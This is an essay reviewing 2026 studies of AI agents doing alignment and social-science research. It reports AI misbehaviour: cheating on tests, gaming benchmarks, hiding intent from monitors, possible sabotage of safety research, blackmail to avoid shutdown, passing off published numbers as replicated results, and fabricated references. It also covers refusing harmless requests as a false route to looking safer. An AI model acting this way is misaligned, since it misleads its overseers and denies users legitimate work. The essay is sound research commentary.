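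In audits of one, three and five turns, the retrained models were safer than the originals in almost every case, but much of the agents' later work had made little difference. On deception, the original model was rated 7.5 in the audits. The method in the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method only to 5.7. On prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with the middle method and to 2.1 with the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether progress had stopped or had become too slow to detect. One method near the bottom of the deception ranking made the model worse, even though its benchmark score was slightly positive.

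These audits also have a weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and another Claude model had designed the training, so a blind spot shared by Claude models could affect the training design, the auditing and the judging.

Petri can also provide the score that agents try to improve. Chen and colleagues gave twelve agents a week to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, and gave another twelve the same task with a 72-billion-parameter model. The average audit rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one. Reducing one kind of harmful behaviour rarely made another much worse.

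The main conflict was between safety and usefulness, because a model can easily look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers therefore rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. In the 32-billion-parameter run, 69 of the 73 rejected versions failed this check. The highest score among them was 48.0 on the study's combined scale of safety improvement, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted version.

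Finally, they tried the approach on an early version of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet received most of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, had to improve it and tested more than 50 solutions within about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

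This went much better than the earlier attempt with Sonnet 4. One likely reason is that the agent searched on the large model, whereas Wen and colleagues had transferred a method found on small models. But the agent was optimizing directly for the audit that supplied the final score, and the study didn't test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks. Anthropic's full training also has to address problems outside those ten, such as political bias. The announcement's claim that the solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the normal procedure therefore compares a narrow job with a much broader one.

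Audits can also be the starting point for a repair. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system that starts with a single example of bad behaviour and tries to remove the wider fault behind it. One agent forms hypotheses about what triggers the behaviour and generates test requests for each. It also writes harmless requests that look similar, so that the model learns to tell the two apart, and sets aside some of the more unusual hypotheses for testing. A second agent then retrains the model repeatedly, changing the mix of examples and the training settings after each result.

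After this treatment, a 7-billion-parameter model's failure rate on an outside test of sycophancy fell from 68% to 42%, so sycophancy was still common. Its score on a test of political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%, and its results on difficult knowledge questions hardly changed. The system's failure rate was only 5.3% on unusual test cases it had written itself, so tests that a system writes for itself can evidently be much easier than outside ones.

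A3 also struggled with Llama 3.1, which quickly lost its general abilities during retraining. To prevent this, the agent had to devote 85% of the training mixture to ordinary material, and the failure rate for sycophancy fell by little more than 2 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers should include safety examples in a model's main training instead of adding them at the end.

### Research without a running score

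Anthropic staff and fellows ran all of these experiments with Claude models as the researchers. The company has published the code, so other groups can check the results. Researchers outside Anthropic have so far tested agents on different tasks, and the agents have done less well on them.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested agents on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The tasks used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. An agent had to find the one feature among 131,072 that best represented a given concept, such as the Portuguese language. It could write its own test sentences and see which features responded. A good test would include English sentences about Portuguese, because a feature that also responds to those may represent the topic rather than the language.

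Across 20 such tasks, the best of ten agents, Kimi K3, scored 65.8, while features selected by human experts scored 85.6. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were less than a point behind Kimi K3. The agents were good at finding features that responded to the right texts and ignored the wrong ones, scoring up to 92.9 compared with the experts' 98.9. They did much worse when the researchers amplified the chosen feature to test whether the model would produce the concept, for instance by replying in Portuguese. On this part, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts scored 57.8.

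Some of that difference may come from the tools. The search interface showed the agents how strongly features responded to a text, but not what amplifying them would do. But Tan and colleagues found that agents also often misread the measurements they had. Anthropic's agents could recover from a misreading because their next score would reveal it. In this test, an agent submitted a single answer and got no feedback from the evaluation, so it had to interpret its evidence correctly. Much safety research also requires interpreting evidence without such feedback, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that on tasks without clear criteria, even human reviewers may miss the errors.

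People still contribute a lot to deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that humans were pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas, and that current agents are not good enough at finding where research has gamed its own measure. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that human ideas brought no benefit, because people had already chosen the failures and benchmarks in that study and the agents didn't have to decide what to measure.

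OpenAI's account of its own research supports the same conclusion, although it covers all of the company's work, not just safety. Fortune (2026) reported that agents there needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and researchers seldom handed over high-level planning. OpenAI nevertheless aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

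## Can people tell whether AI-made safety research is correct?

A benchmark can show that fewer jailbreaks now work on a model, but not whether the model is safe to release, which a company eventually has to decide. Researchers disagree about how much AI systems can help with that decision and whether people would notice if the systems got it wrong.

### Starting with research that experiments can test

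Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats on tests. What he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, is harder, because no single number shows whether an experiment was sound or a hypothesis fits the data. Scientists still have a good record of settling such questions, because they can run more experiments and check one another's mathematics. People can judge the third kind, conceptual research, only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, speculation about the future and some political debate, where disagreements can last for generations.

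Whether Carlsmith counts research as conceptual depends on which checks are available, and has little to do with how deep the idea is. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. Ideas can also become testable later. Researchers now run experiments on AI systems that deceive their trainers, a problem people worried about long before such experiments were possible.

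Much alignment research already resembles normal science. In one experiment Carlsmith cites, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. In another, researchers penalised a model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning, and it stopped revealing them but kept cheating. Alignment researchers can inspect and alter any part of a model and can often repeat an experiment quickly, while neuroscientists have far less access to the brain. Carlsmith therefore expects that people can check this work about as well as they check biology. He is more worried about checking overall strategies, new theories of what could go wrong, and arguments that a particular system is safe.

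His plan is to automate experimental research first and use a great deal of it to learn how to evaluate conceptual research. For example, researchers could test a method for using AI to help people judge work outside their expertise. They could keep recent results in string theory, a branch of theoretical physics, out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to try to reach those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether the method helps readers find them.

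Other experiments would study how skills carry over from easy tasks to hard ones. If people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that a model trained on levels 1 and 2 can also solve level 3 problems.

The plan sounds circular because it uses AI to build the AI that would do the difficult research. Carlsmith replies that people don't need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics, and the same may be true of conceptual alignment research. But he concedes that somebody has to combine many experimental results into one estimate of how dangerous such an AI is, which is partly conceptual work. So people need some of the hardest kind of judgement before they have the AI meant to help with it.

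Carlsmith describes several ways that automating alignment research could fail. An AI researcher might tell its evaluators what they want to hear, exploit a faulty test or produce work that nobody knows how to assess. A misaligned one might also deliberately sabotage the research. Alignment is also a young field, with few experts and few examples of good work for a model to learn from. A company might assign too little computing power and staff to the project, or run out of time even after building a good automated researcher. Carlsmith's only answer to a lack of resources is that people will have to put in the work and make the time.

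He takes some comfort in companies having commercial reasons to solve the evaluation problem, since they want AI to develop medicines and business strategies, which are also hard to judge. But they may automate AI development first and reach biology only when their systems are much more dangerous. And while a company can repeat a failed training run, it may not get a second chance after a flawed safety argument leads it to release a dangerous model.

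### What the company needs to know

Bowkis and colleagues focus on that flawed safety argument. They consider a plan much like Carlsmith's, in which each generation of research agents helps show that the next is safe. The new agents then join the work on their successors.

The main product of this research is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that a new model is pursuing a hidden goal. The company needs this estimate to be low and calibrated before it releases the model. If assessments are calibrated, about 1% of models with an estimated risk of 1% are pursuing a hidden goal. When the new model will do safety research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next model.

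The evidence comes only from proxies such as honesty tests, so someone has to judge how much each result shows about the new model. Capabilities researchers have an easier job because they can usually measure the ability they want to improve.

Tasks that look checkable can involve similar decisions. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, invent the scenarios and interpret what the model does in them. It may then report a precise failure rate that depends heavily on those choices.

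At first, people would make the most important judgements while agents ran the experiments. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of the judgements later, including designing new measures and writing the assessments. Human researchers would become something like a funder reading reports from the projects it supports. If an agent designed a measure with a hidden flaw, every later study that tried to improve the score on that measure would inherit the flaw.

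### Ten studies with one shared flaw

Suppose a new model is dangerous, and a company runs ten studies that each have a 20% chance of wrongly finding it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Otherwise, at least one study correctly finds the model dangerous, and the company can investigate.

Suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 5% chance the theory is wrong in a way that spoils them all. The company will then miss the danger at least 5% of the time, which is about 500,000 times as often as before. Each study can still have an error rate of 20%, so checking each study's reliability separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

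The mistake carries over into the safety assessment. Suppose the company initially thought there was a 10% chance the model was dangerous, and that the studies never raise a false alarm about a safe model. By Bayes' rule, the risk remaining after ten reassuring results is about 1 in 90 million if the errors are independent, but about 1 in 180 with the shared flaw. Ten more studies based on the same theory would barely change the 1 in 180 figure. A single study that didn't depend on the theory would reduce it to about 1 in 900, even if that study too had a 20% chance of missing the danger.

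The 5% is invented, and a real company would have to guess the true figure. Its assessment would still depend more on that guess than on whether it had run ten studies or twenty.

Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example without the numbers, in which ten papers all assume that the best way to understand an AI agent's behaviour is through the persona the model has adopted. Papers can also share errors because copies of the same model wrote them, or because their human reviewers have the same biases.

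Some of these connections are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity. Others can't be found by comparing papers two at a time. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider whether the first lands heads, whether the second does, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing any two gives you the third. New abilities can also create connections suddenly. If a model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't may become worthless at the same time.

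A company could simplify the problem by basing its assessment on a few important papers. But if an agent chose the papers, people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also point to methods from safety engineering that map which pieces of evidence depend on one another. These maps should help with connections people know about, but less with those they haven't noticed.

### Are AI's mistakes harder to spot?

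Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why these problems could be worse when AI does the research.

Developers train models partly on human approval, which tends to remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining mistakes may be so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for covert goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model also have more in common than human research groups do, so they are less likely to catch one another's errors. The copies can also produce so many papers that reviewers have to hurry, and an assessment that uses more papers may contain more hidden connections. A solution for a superintelligent system might rest on arguments that people can't follow.

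These arguments are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research. They do show that current models make errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. The experiment by Wen and colleagues gives mixed evidence on whether people would notice such errors. The agents' methods were mostly easy to understand, but their ways of cheating surprised the researchers.

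Another objection is that people can adjust for unreliable research. If a company gave a thousand AI-written papers only as much weight as ten good human ones, its assessment could still be calibrated. The plan would then fail because it was too slow, since most of the extra research would count for little. But the company would have to know roughly how much to discount the research, and a company in a hurry to release its model has a reason to discount it only slightly.

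Bowkis and colleagues' last premise is that the company may discover its mistake too late. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and the theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Science often recovers from bad judgement this way, though less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, a mistake could go unnoticed until a misaligned model does serious harm after its release.

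So far, developers have been able to learn from the models they release. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests and that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, reports that fairly simple changes to training made its models behave much better during 2025. In the company's tests since Claude Sonnet 4.5, models working as agents have almost never taken harmful actions such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. He bases his overall judgement mainly on automated audits, which he calls very imperfect but the best measure available.

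Leike doesn't think this settles the question for more capable systems. People can still read and understand what today's models do, and he expects many current methods to stop working in the same way once they can't. But he still holds, as he did in 2022, that people only have to build a trustworthy AI researcher and can leave the work on superintelligence to it. He thinks human researchers should be able to follow its work because alignment research is their own field. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that being able to read the work is enough, because a reviewer can understand every paper and still misjudge what the papers show together.

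### When a benchmark decides

In reply to Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues say that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human," decides whether a repair works in their experiment. This is a good answer for the failures they studied, because people can see that the retrained model lies less on questions the agent never saw, even if they don't follow the agent's reasoning about deception.

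People still had to decide which benchmarks to trust. Before accepting one, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. Human judgement is more reliable for these checks because it is easier to tell whether one answer is a lie than whether a new theory of deception is correct. Some benchmarks also relied on an AI judge.

Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research. No benchmark exists for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. The company would still have to combine the scores into an overall safety assessment, and all the benchmarks might miss the same problem.

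Leike thinks researchers can make more of the work measurable. Where no good measure exists, they could write detailed marking criteria, let agents work towards a high mark and rewrite the criteria whenever the agents exploit them. Agents could make up for poor judgement about which ideas to pursue by trying a great many and replicating the most interesting results several times.

Replication would expose results that came from luck. It would be less likely to expose a mistaken assumption, because copies of the same model might make the same mistake each time. Using a different model or method would be a better test, for the same reason that one independent study helped more than ten similar ones in the example above.

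Leike also says that decisions requiring good research judgement take up only a small fraction of his team's time. If so, automating the rest could greatly speed up the work even if people still made those decisions. But a decision that takes little time can still be very important, such as whether to release a model.

### Training agents on easier tasks

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to make agents reliable at hard-to-check research. The first is to train an agent on a related task that developers can grade, and rely on the skill carrying over to the research.

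Suppose developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, but they find such experiments hard to judge. They could instead train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn what makes models lie. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict bad measurements. The developers also can't confirm that the skill has carried over to designing experiments unless they can judge the agent's experiments or have a theory of how models generalise that is good enough to predict whether the skill will transfer.

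Some people expect that training models on more and more checkable tasks will eventually give them good judgement about everything else. They point out that models have become good at writing, even though no formula defines good writing. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can recognise good writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on human feedback about it. Human feedback is much less useful when people's judgements are systematically wrong.

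Bowkis and colleagues want to know whether an agent's own research judgement carries over, and the experiments of 2026 offer only indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues' repairs carried over to hidden tests much better when the agents had worked on several benchmarks at once, which suggests that varied training tasks help. But that result is about how the retrained models behave, not about the agents' research judgement.

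The study by Kirgis and colleagues comes closer to that question. Its agents were good at the engineering but gave up on promising ideas too early, so their skill at the checkable parts of research hadn't led to equally good judgement about the rest. Two projects are too few to show that such skill never will.

### Helping people judge

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which tries to improve the judgements themselves. In one version, called debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct and a person decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to check the whole answer, because the system arguing against it can point out the step where any mistake occurs. This suits mathematical proofs, because one false step is enough to reject a proof.

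A safety assessment is more difficult because a debate might narrow the disagreement to whether an experiment on a small model is good evidence about a large one, and experts might disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues think that breaking up a problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

The answers then have to be combined. In a safety assessment, each answer is a probability, and many may depend on the same uncertain assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine such probabilities. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, also helped propose debate in 2018, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the method.

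Practical results have been disappointing so far. Leike reports that his team focused its scalable oversight research on hard-to-check tasks for much of 2025 without making much progress. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that extra reasoning doesn't help on the tasks for which it had correct answers, which left the methods little to improve. This is one company's short account, without data. But Leike is otherwise optimistic about automated alignment research, so he has little reason to exaggerate the failure.

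Theorists have made some progress with debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) sets out rules for debates in which the human judge has limited abilities, and proves that they are "instance optimal". Roughly, no other rules could do better on any particular problem without further assumptions about how human judgements are structured. Improving on them may therefore require learning more about how people judge and where they go wrong.

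Irving now doubts that experiments alone will be enough. *Sequent* (2026), by Irving, Alex HT and colleagues, argues that AI companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to provide confidence about a superintelligence before anyone trains it. If this is right, Carlsmith's plan to begin with experiments could produce a lot of useful research and still leave a company unable to make its most important decision, which is whether to train a superintelligence.

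Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which reviewers could examine far more closely than several thousand papers. A separate agent would then try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much information the new studies had preserved. But if the original papers all shared a false assumption, the new studies could repeat it and still score very well.

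Researchers could also measure directly how many errors people miss. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own AI assistance, tries to find them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar test, in which safety researchers would receive faulty work from an AI without being told about the faults. If they missed fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to catch subtle ones. The proposal's author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might. A successful version would help a company decide how far to discount AI-written research. The company might still discount it too little, because planted errors could be easier to find than those that remain after an AI is trained on human approval.

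## What has AI achieved in the analysis of social data?

Data analysis is easier to check than a safety assessment, because a second person can repeat it from the same public records and compare the results. Graham Straus, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, did this for the paper that Andy Hall had Claude extend in under an hour. Straus collected the new data and ran the analysis without AI, then reviewed Claude's code.

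### A voting study redone by hand

In the original study, published in 2020, Hall and three colleagues examined what happens when a county mails a ballot to every voter. Counties in California, Utah and Washington made this switch in different years. The researchers compared how turnout and the Democratic vote share changed in counties that had switched and in counties of the same state that hadn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, so they also ran versions that allowed each county its own trend. They found that universal voting by mail raised turnout by about two percentage points and gave neither party a clear advantage.

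Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a lot of material to start from. Hall says in the Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science* that he first gave it the old paper with all the replication materials and asked for a plan. It then had to reproduce the old results, collect the election data for 2020 to 2024 and rerun the analysis.

Straus and Hall (2026) report in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* that Claude Code reproduced the paper's original estimates exactly. It also found the right date for the adoption of universal voting by mail in 29 of 30 California counties. Straus at first made the same mistake about the thirtieth because the state's website was unclear. The election figures that Claude and Straus each collected matched almost perfectly. In the main analysis, Claude estimated that universal voting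 by mail raises the Democratic share by 0.3 percentage points and Straus estimated 0.4, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. For turnout, Claude's basic estimate was 2.6 points and Straus's was 2.3.

Claude left out the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington. Straus and Hall call this its most important error, but it hardly changed the estimates because every county in those two states had already switched.

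Straus's audit also describes a problem that seems more serious. California mailed a ballot to every voter in 2020 because of the pandemic, and later made this permanent. Claude kept the original study's rule, under which a California county counted as having switched only once it adopted a particular state law. So from 2020 on, Claude compared counties that mailed everyone a ballot with other counties that did the same. None of the three states had any real comparison counties left, so the new elections provided little evidence about the policy's effect. When Straus counted all of California as having switched, the estimated Democratic gain in the main analysis rose from 0.4 to 0.9 points. The close match between his 0.4 and Claude's 0.3 hides this problem because both figures use the original rule.

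Claude did worst where it had no published analysis to follow. Hall had asked it to compare the effects before and after 2018, but it never did. When Straus made the comparison, the effect on turnout almost disappeared after 2018 in one version, as one would expect if the comparison counties were now mailing ballots too. Claude instead added several analyses of its own, without the adjustment for county trends. In one of these, it described the sample as only those counties that eventually adopted the law, but it had written code specifically to include the others. Claude also kept poor records of how it had collected the data.

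In Free Systems' *The 100x Research Institution*, Hall estimates that Claude's work cost about $10, compared with $1,040 for two days of a skilled graduate student's time. The comparison leaves out the several days Straus spent checking the work.

An agent's code still needs checking even when it runs normally. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with ordinary chatbots. The agents eliminated almost all the failures in which a script crashes or returns only some of its results, but only about half of those in which it runs normally and returns a wrong number.

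### Reproducing published results

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, contains 221 tasks, such as finding a particular coefficient or reading a value from a plot. The agent gets a study's data and code, with the title and authors removed, and has to make the code run. This can be difficult because old research code often needs software that has changed or looks for files in a folder that existed only on the author's computer.

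Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, got 62.1% with GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Code answered every task correctly for 78.0% of the papers, compared with 35.8% for Codex. Claude Code always got the code to run, whereas Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks. Both agents did far better than those of 2024, the best of which scored 19% on the hardest level of a similar benchmark covering several sciences.

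These figures don't show how much of social science is reproducible, because the researchers had first run the code by hand and kept only results that came out the same three times. The exceptions were 10 tasks that nobody could complete because data or code were missing. For these, the correct response was to report that the result couldn't be reproduced.

Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the test, giving the agents the published paper as well. In another version, they also prompted the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the published ones.

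| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, paper and prompt | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

With only the code and data, both agents recognised every impossible task. When they also had the paper, they sometimes presented its numbers as their own results. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's drop from 100% to 70% to the prompt. But the paper alone had already reduced its score to 63.3%, so there is no sign that the prompt lowered it further. Codex seems to have been more sensitive to the prompt. With ten impossible tasks and three attempts at each, a difference of a few percentage points means little.

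The prompt also made Codex better at the ordinary tasks, mainly by cutting its rate of failing to produce an answer from 17.8% to 0.5%. Pressure to match a known result helps an agent that can reach the result, but does damage otherwise. A journal that wants an independent check could avoid this problem by giving the agent only the code and data, then comparing its answer with the paper.

Writing analysis code from scratch is harder than repairing it. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write the code from scratch for 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The three best agents' estimates had the same sign as the original estimates more than 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence intervals more than 70% of the time. An agent that gets the direction of an effect wrong in perhaps one case out of eight is useful for finding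 papers that deserve a closer look, but its result for any one paper could easily be wrong.

### The same question for people and agents

Researchers have to make many choices that their data don't settle. In an earlier experiment, 73 teams of social scientists used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the question to Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5, and ran each agent 20 times.

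Copies of the same AI model analysed the data in different ways here, despite the fear that they would all take the same approach. Claude Code tried an average of 53 versions of the analysis per run and Codex tried 18, compared with 16 for a random sample of 20 human teams. Most estimates in all three groups showed no clear effect. The confidence interval included zero for 77% of estimates from Claude Code, 61% from Codex and 59% from the human teams.

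The researchers also had the agents try to reproduce the 2014 study that had prompted the original experiment. Given only a description of the methods, the agents matched the sign and significance of roughly 70% to 80% of its estimates. They matched all of the numbers only when they had the code, partly because the published description left out small decisions, such as how to handle the income value 999,996, which meant that the person hadn't answered.

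When a prompt told Claude Code to look for results that supported a hypothesis, the share of its runs that found support rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates stayed much the same. An analyst might decide in advance, for example, that the hypothesis counts as supported only if four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant. Under the biased prompt, Claude Code tended to leave out such a rule rather than weaken it, which left it free to choose its conclusion.

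A subtler prompt, which gave the agents the persona of a researcher opposed to immigration, changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Among the human teams, researchers' prior views were associated with both their methods and their conclusions. So on this question, both agents' conclusions were less tied to a suggested opinion than the researchers' conclusions were to their own opinions, but Claude Code followed a direct instruction to find support. People who commission research could guard against this by writing the decision rule before the analysis and applying it to the estimates themselves.

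The economist Serafin Grundl compared people and AI agents on a question about cause and effect. According to RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), 146 human research teams and three AI systems estimated how DACA affected full-time employment. DACA is an American programme that gives work permits and protection from deportation to some immigrants who arrived illegally as children. In the first of three tasks, the analysts could design almost the whole study themselves. In the second, they had to follow a set research design, and in the third they also received a cleaned dataset.

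The median estimates of people and AI agents were similar. Both groups' estimates varied a lot, but people's were more often far from the middle, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026). RM Compare, which sells software for assessing students' work, adds that repeated runs of one AI model sometimes disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, found similar disagreement when 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-trading data. The agents often chose different ways to measure the same thing.

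A researcher who runs an agent once therefore sees only one of many answers it might have given. Running it fifty times would show how much the result depends on choices of method. Doing the same with fifty human teams would be far too expensive. But a narrow spread of estimates doesn't make the middle one right. Nobody knows the true effect of DACA on employment, so comparing the agents with the human teams can't show whether the teams with the most extreme estimates were careless or had noticed something the agents missed.

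### A thousand policy papers

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) takes automation furthest. The Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich runs it to find out whether AI agents can evaluate public policies without human help. The agents fetch public data such as surveys and government records, estimate a policy's effects and write a complete paper. The lab publishes everything, including failed attempts. By April 2026, the agents had written 1,000 papers.

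An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares the papers in pairs, with one another and with human-written papers from leading economics journals. It is instructed to reward new questions, convincing evidence of cause and effect and honesty about limitations, even if a study finds no effect, and to mark down papers with shallow analysis or failed checks. The results feed into a rating system like those used for chess players.

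*Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) reports that human papers are rated well above AI papers, with an average Elo rating of 1743 for 41 human papers and 1263 for 981 AI papers. By the standard Elo formula, a paper rated 480 points higher should win about 94% of its comparisons, though this figure is calculated from the average ratings and is not a count of actual wins. Some AI papers did much better than the AI average.

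The judge may have seen the human papers, or earlier drafts of them, in its training data. It may also rank papers on familiar topics higher, and Zampa recommends checking its decisions against those of human reviewers. Such rankings are uncertain. In Grundl's study, three AI models compared the teams' code and reports, and all three ranked the human work last on average. The two results could both be right, since papers from the best journals are much stronger than the work of 146 ordinary teams. But a high rank from an AI judge doesn't show that an estimate is correct. To check that, someone would have to examine a sample of APE papers as Straus examined one.

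Zampa also tested whether the agents do better on topics that economists have already studied heavily. He used a language model to place the summary of each APE paper among those of 1.67 million other economics publications, so that similar summaries lay close together. He then looked at each paper's 100 nearest neighbours and gave each neighbour this weight:

weight = exp((similarity − 1) ÷ 0.1)

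A neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.7 has a weight of only 0.05. A paper's score is the average of the 100 weights, so it is high only if many very similar papers exist.

For AI papers, a rise of one standard deviation in this score was associated with 45 more Elo points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). For human papers, it was associated with 11 more (−34 to 56). Zampa concludes that agents probably write better papers on familiar ground, and that the judge's taste can't fully explain this because the human papers don't show the same pattern. But 41 human papers are too few to establish that. The difference between the two groups isn't statistically significant by Elo, though it is by the project's more cautious rating. The effect is also modest, since 45 points would raise a paper's chance of beating an equally rated one from 50% to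 about 56%.

If the pattern holds, it matters for research on AI's effects on society, where many questions are new. An agent could draw on hundreds of papers about minimum wages, but far fewer about what households would do if most paid work disappeared.

### More research, or more bad research?

Hall thinks AI could let a small research group attempt far more. In his plan, a few senior scholars would each direct dozens of agents, and eventually hundreds. They could trace every provision of the American tax code to its origin, or build a database of electoral rules in more than 100 democracies. An agent would reproduce every new paper from its raw data before publication. Important studies would update automatically, so legislators debating voting by mail in 2028 would see results that include the 2026 elections. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta and from a16z crypto, an investment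 firm.

His own study shows why automatic updates would need supervision. California changed its law in 2020, which left the old analysis without a proper comparison group, but Claude kept using the old definition. A system that reran the analysis after every election would have repeated the error, each time with more data and apparently greater precision.

Hall also recognises that agents can't produce new natural experiments, which are situations where a policy reaches some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If only one country adopts a policy, and adopts it everywhere on the same day, a hundred agents will have no more comparison groups than one economist would, so more analysis will mostly produce more versions of the same comparison.

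Hall warns of a flood of confident papers that are wrong. Researchers could also have agents try many analyses and publish only the statistically significant ones, a practice called p-hacking. If an agent runs 100 independent tests for effects that don't exist, about five will look significant at the usual 5% threshold. A third risk is that researchers will favour small questions because AI can check the answers. He proposes having experts oversee and audit the agents and demanding stronger evidence, including repeated tests as new data arrive.

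Zampa is more worried about what happens to researchers. If universities hire fewer junior staff because agents can do standard studies, they may later have fewer people able to ask original questions. He presents this as a possibility that his data can't confirm.

There is little evidence yet of how far this has gone. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Agent users posted more working papers than colleagues in the same field and at the same career stage. Anthropic notes that they may already have been more productive. The number of papers also does not measure their quality.

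### Testing human checkpoints

If agents make mistakes that only an expert would notice, researchers need to know where in a project the expert should step in. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, compared two ways of producing an economics paper with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the unsupervised version, the model went through every stage on its own, writing its own code to prepare and analyse the data. In the supervised version, fixed programs prepared the data and calculated the estimates, and a person had to approve the work at three points:

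- the research question
- the argument that the analysis can separate cause from correlation, before seeing the final estimates
- publication

The researchers ran each version 25 times on each of four datasets, for 200 runs. Three experts judged whether the data could answer the question, whether the causal argument was credible and whether the text matched the results. They found a critical failure in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the supervised ones. Fabrications such as made-up references were the main fault in 21 unsupervised runs and three supervised ones.

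One supervised run shows how the checkpoints worked. The model planned to compare rural and urban residents to estimate how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation. A standard test showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, which undermined the comparison. The AI reviewers at first played this down, and early drafts suggested that a smaller sample might fix it. The person at the last checkpoint refused to approve the paper.

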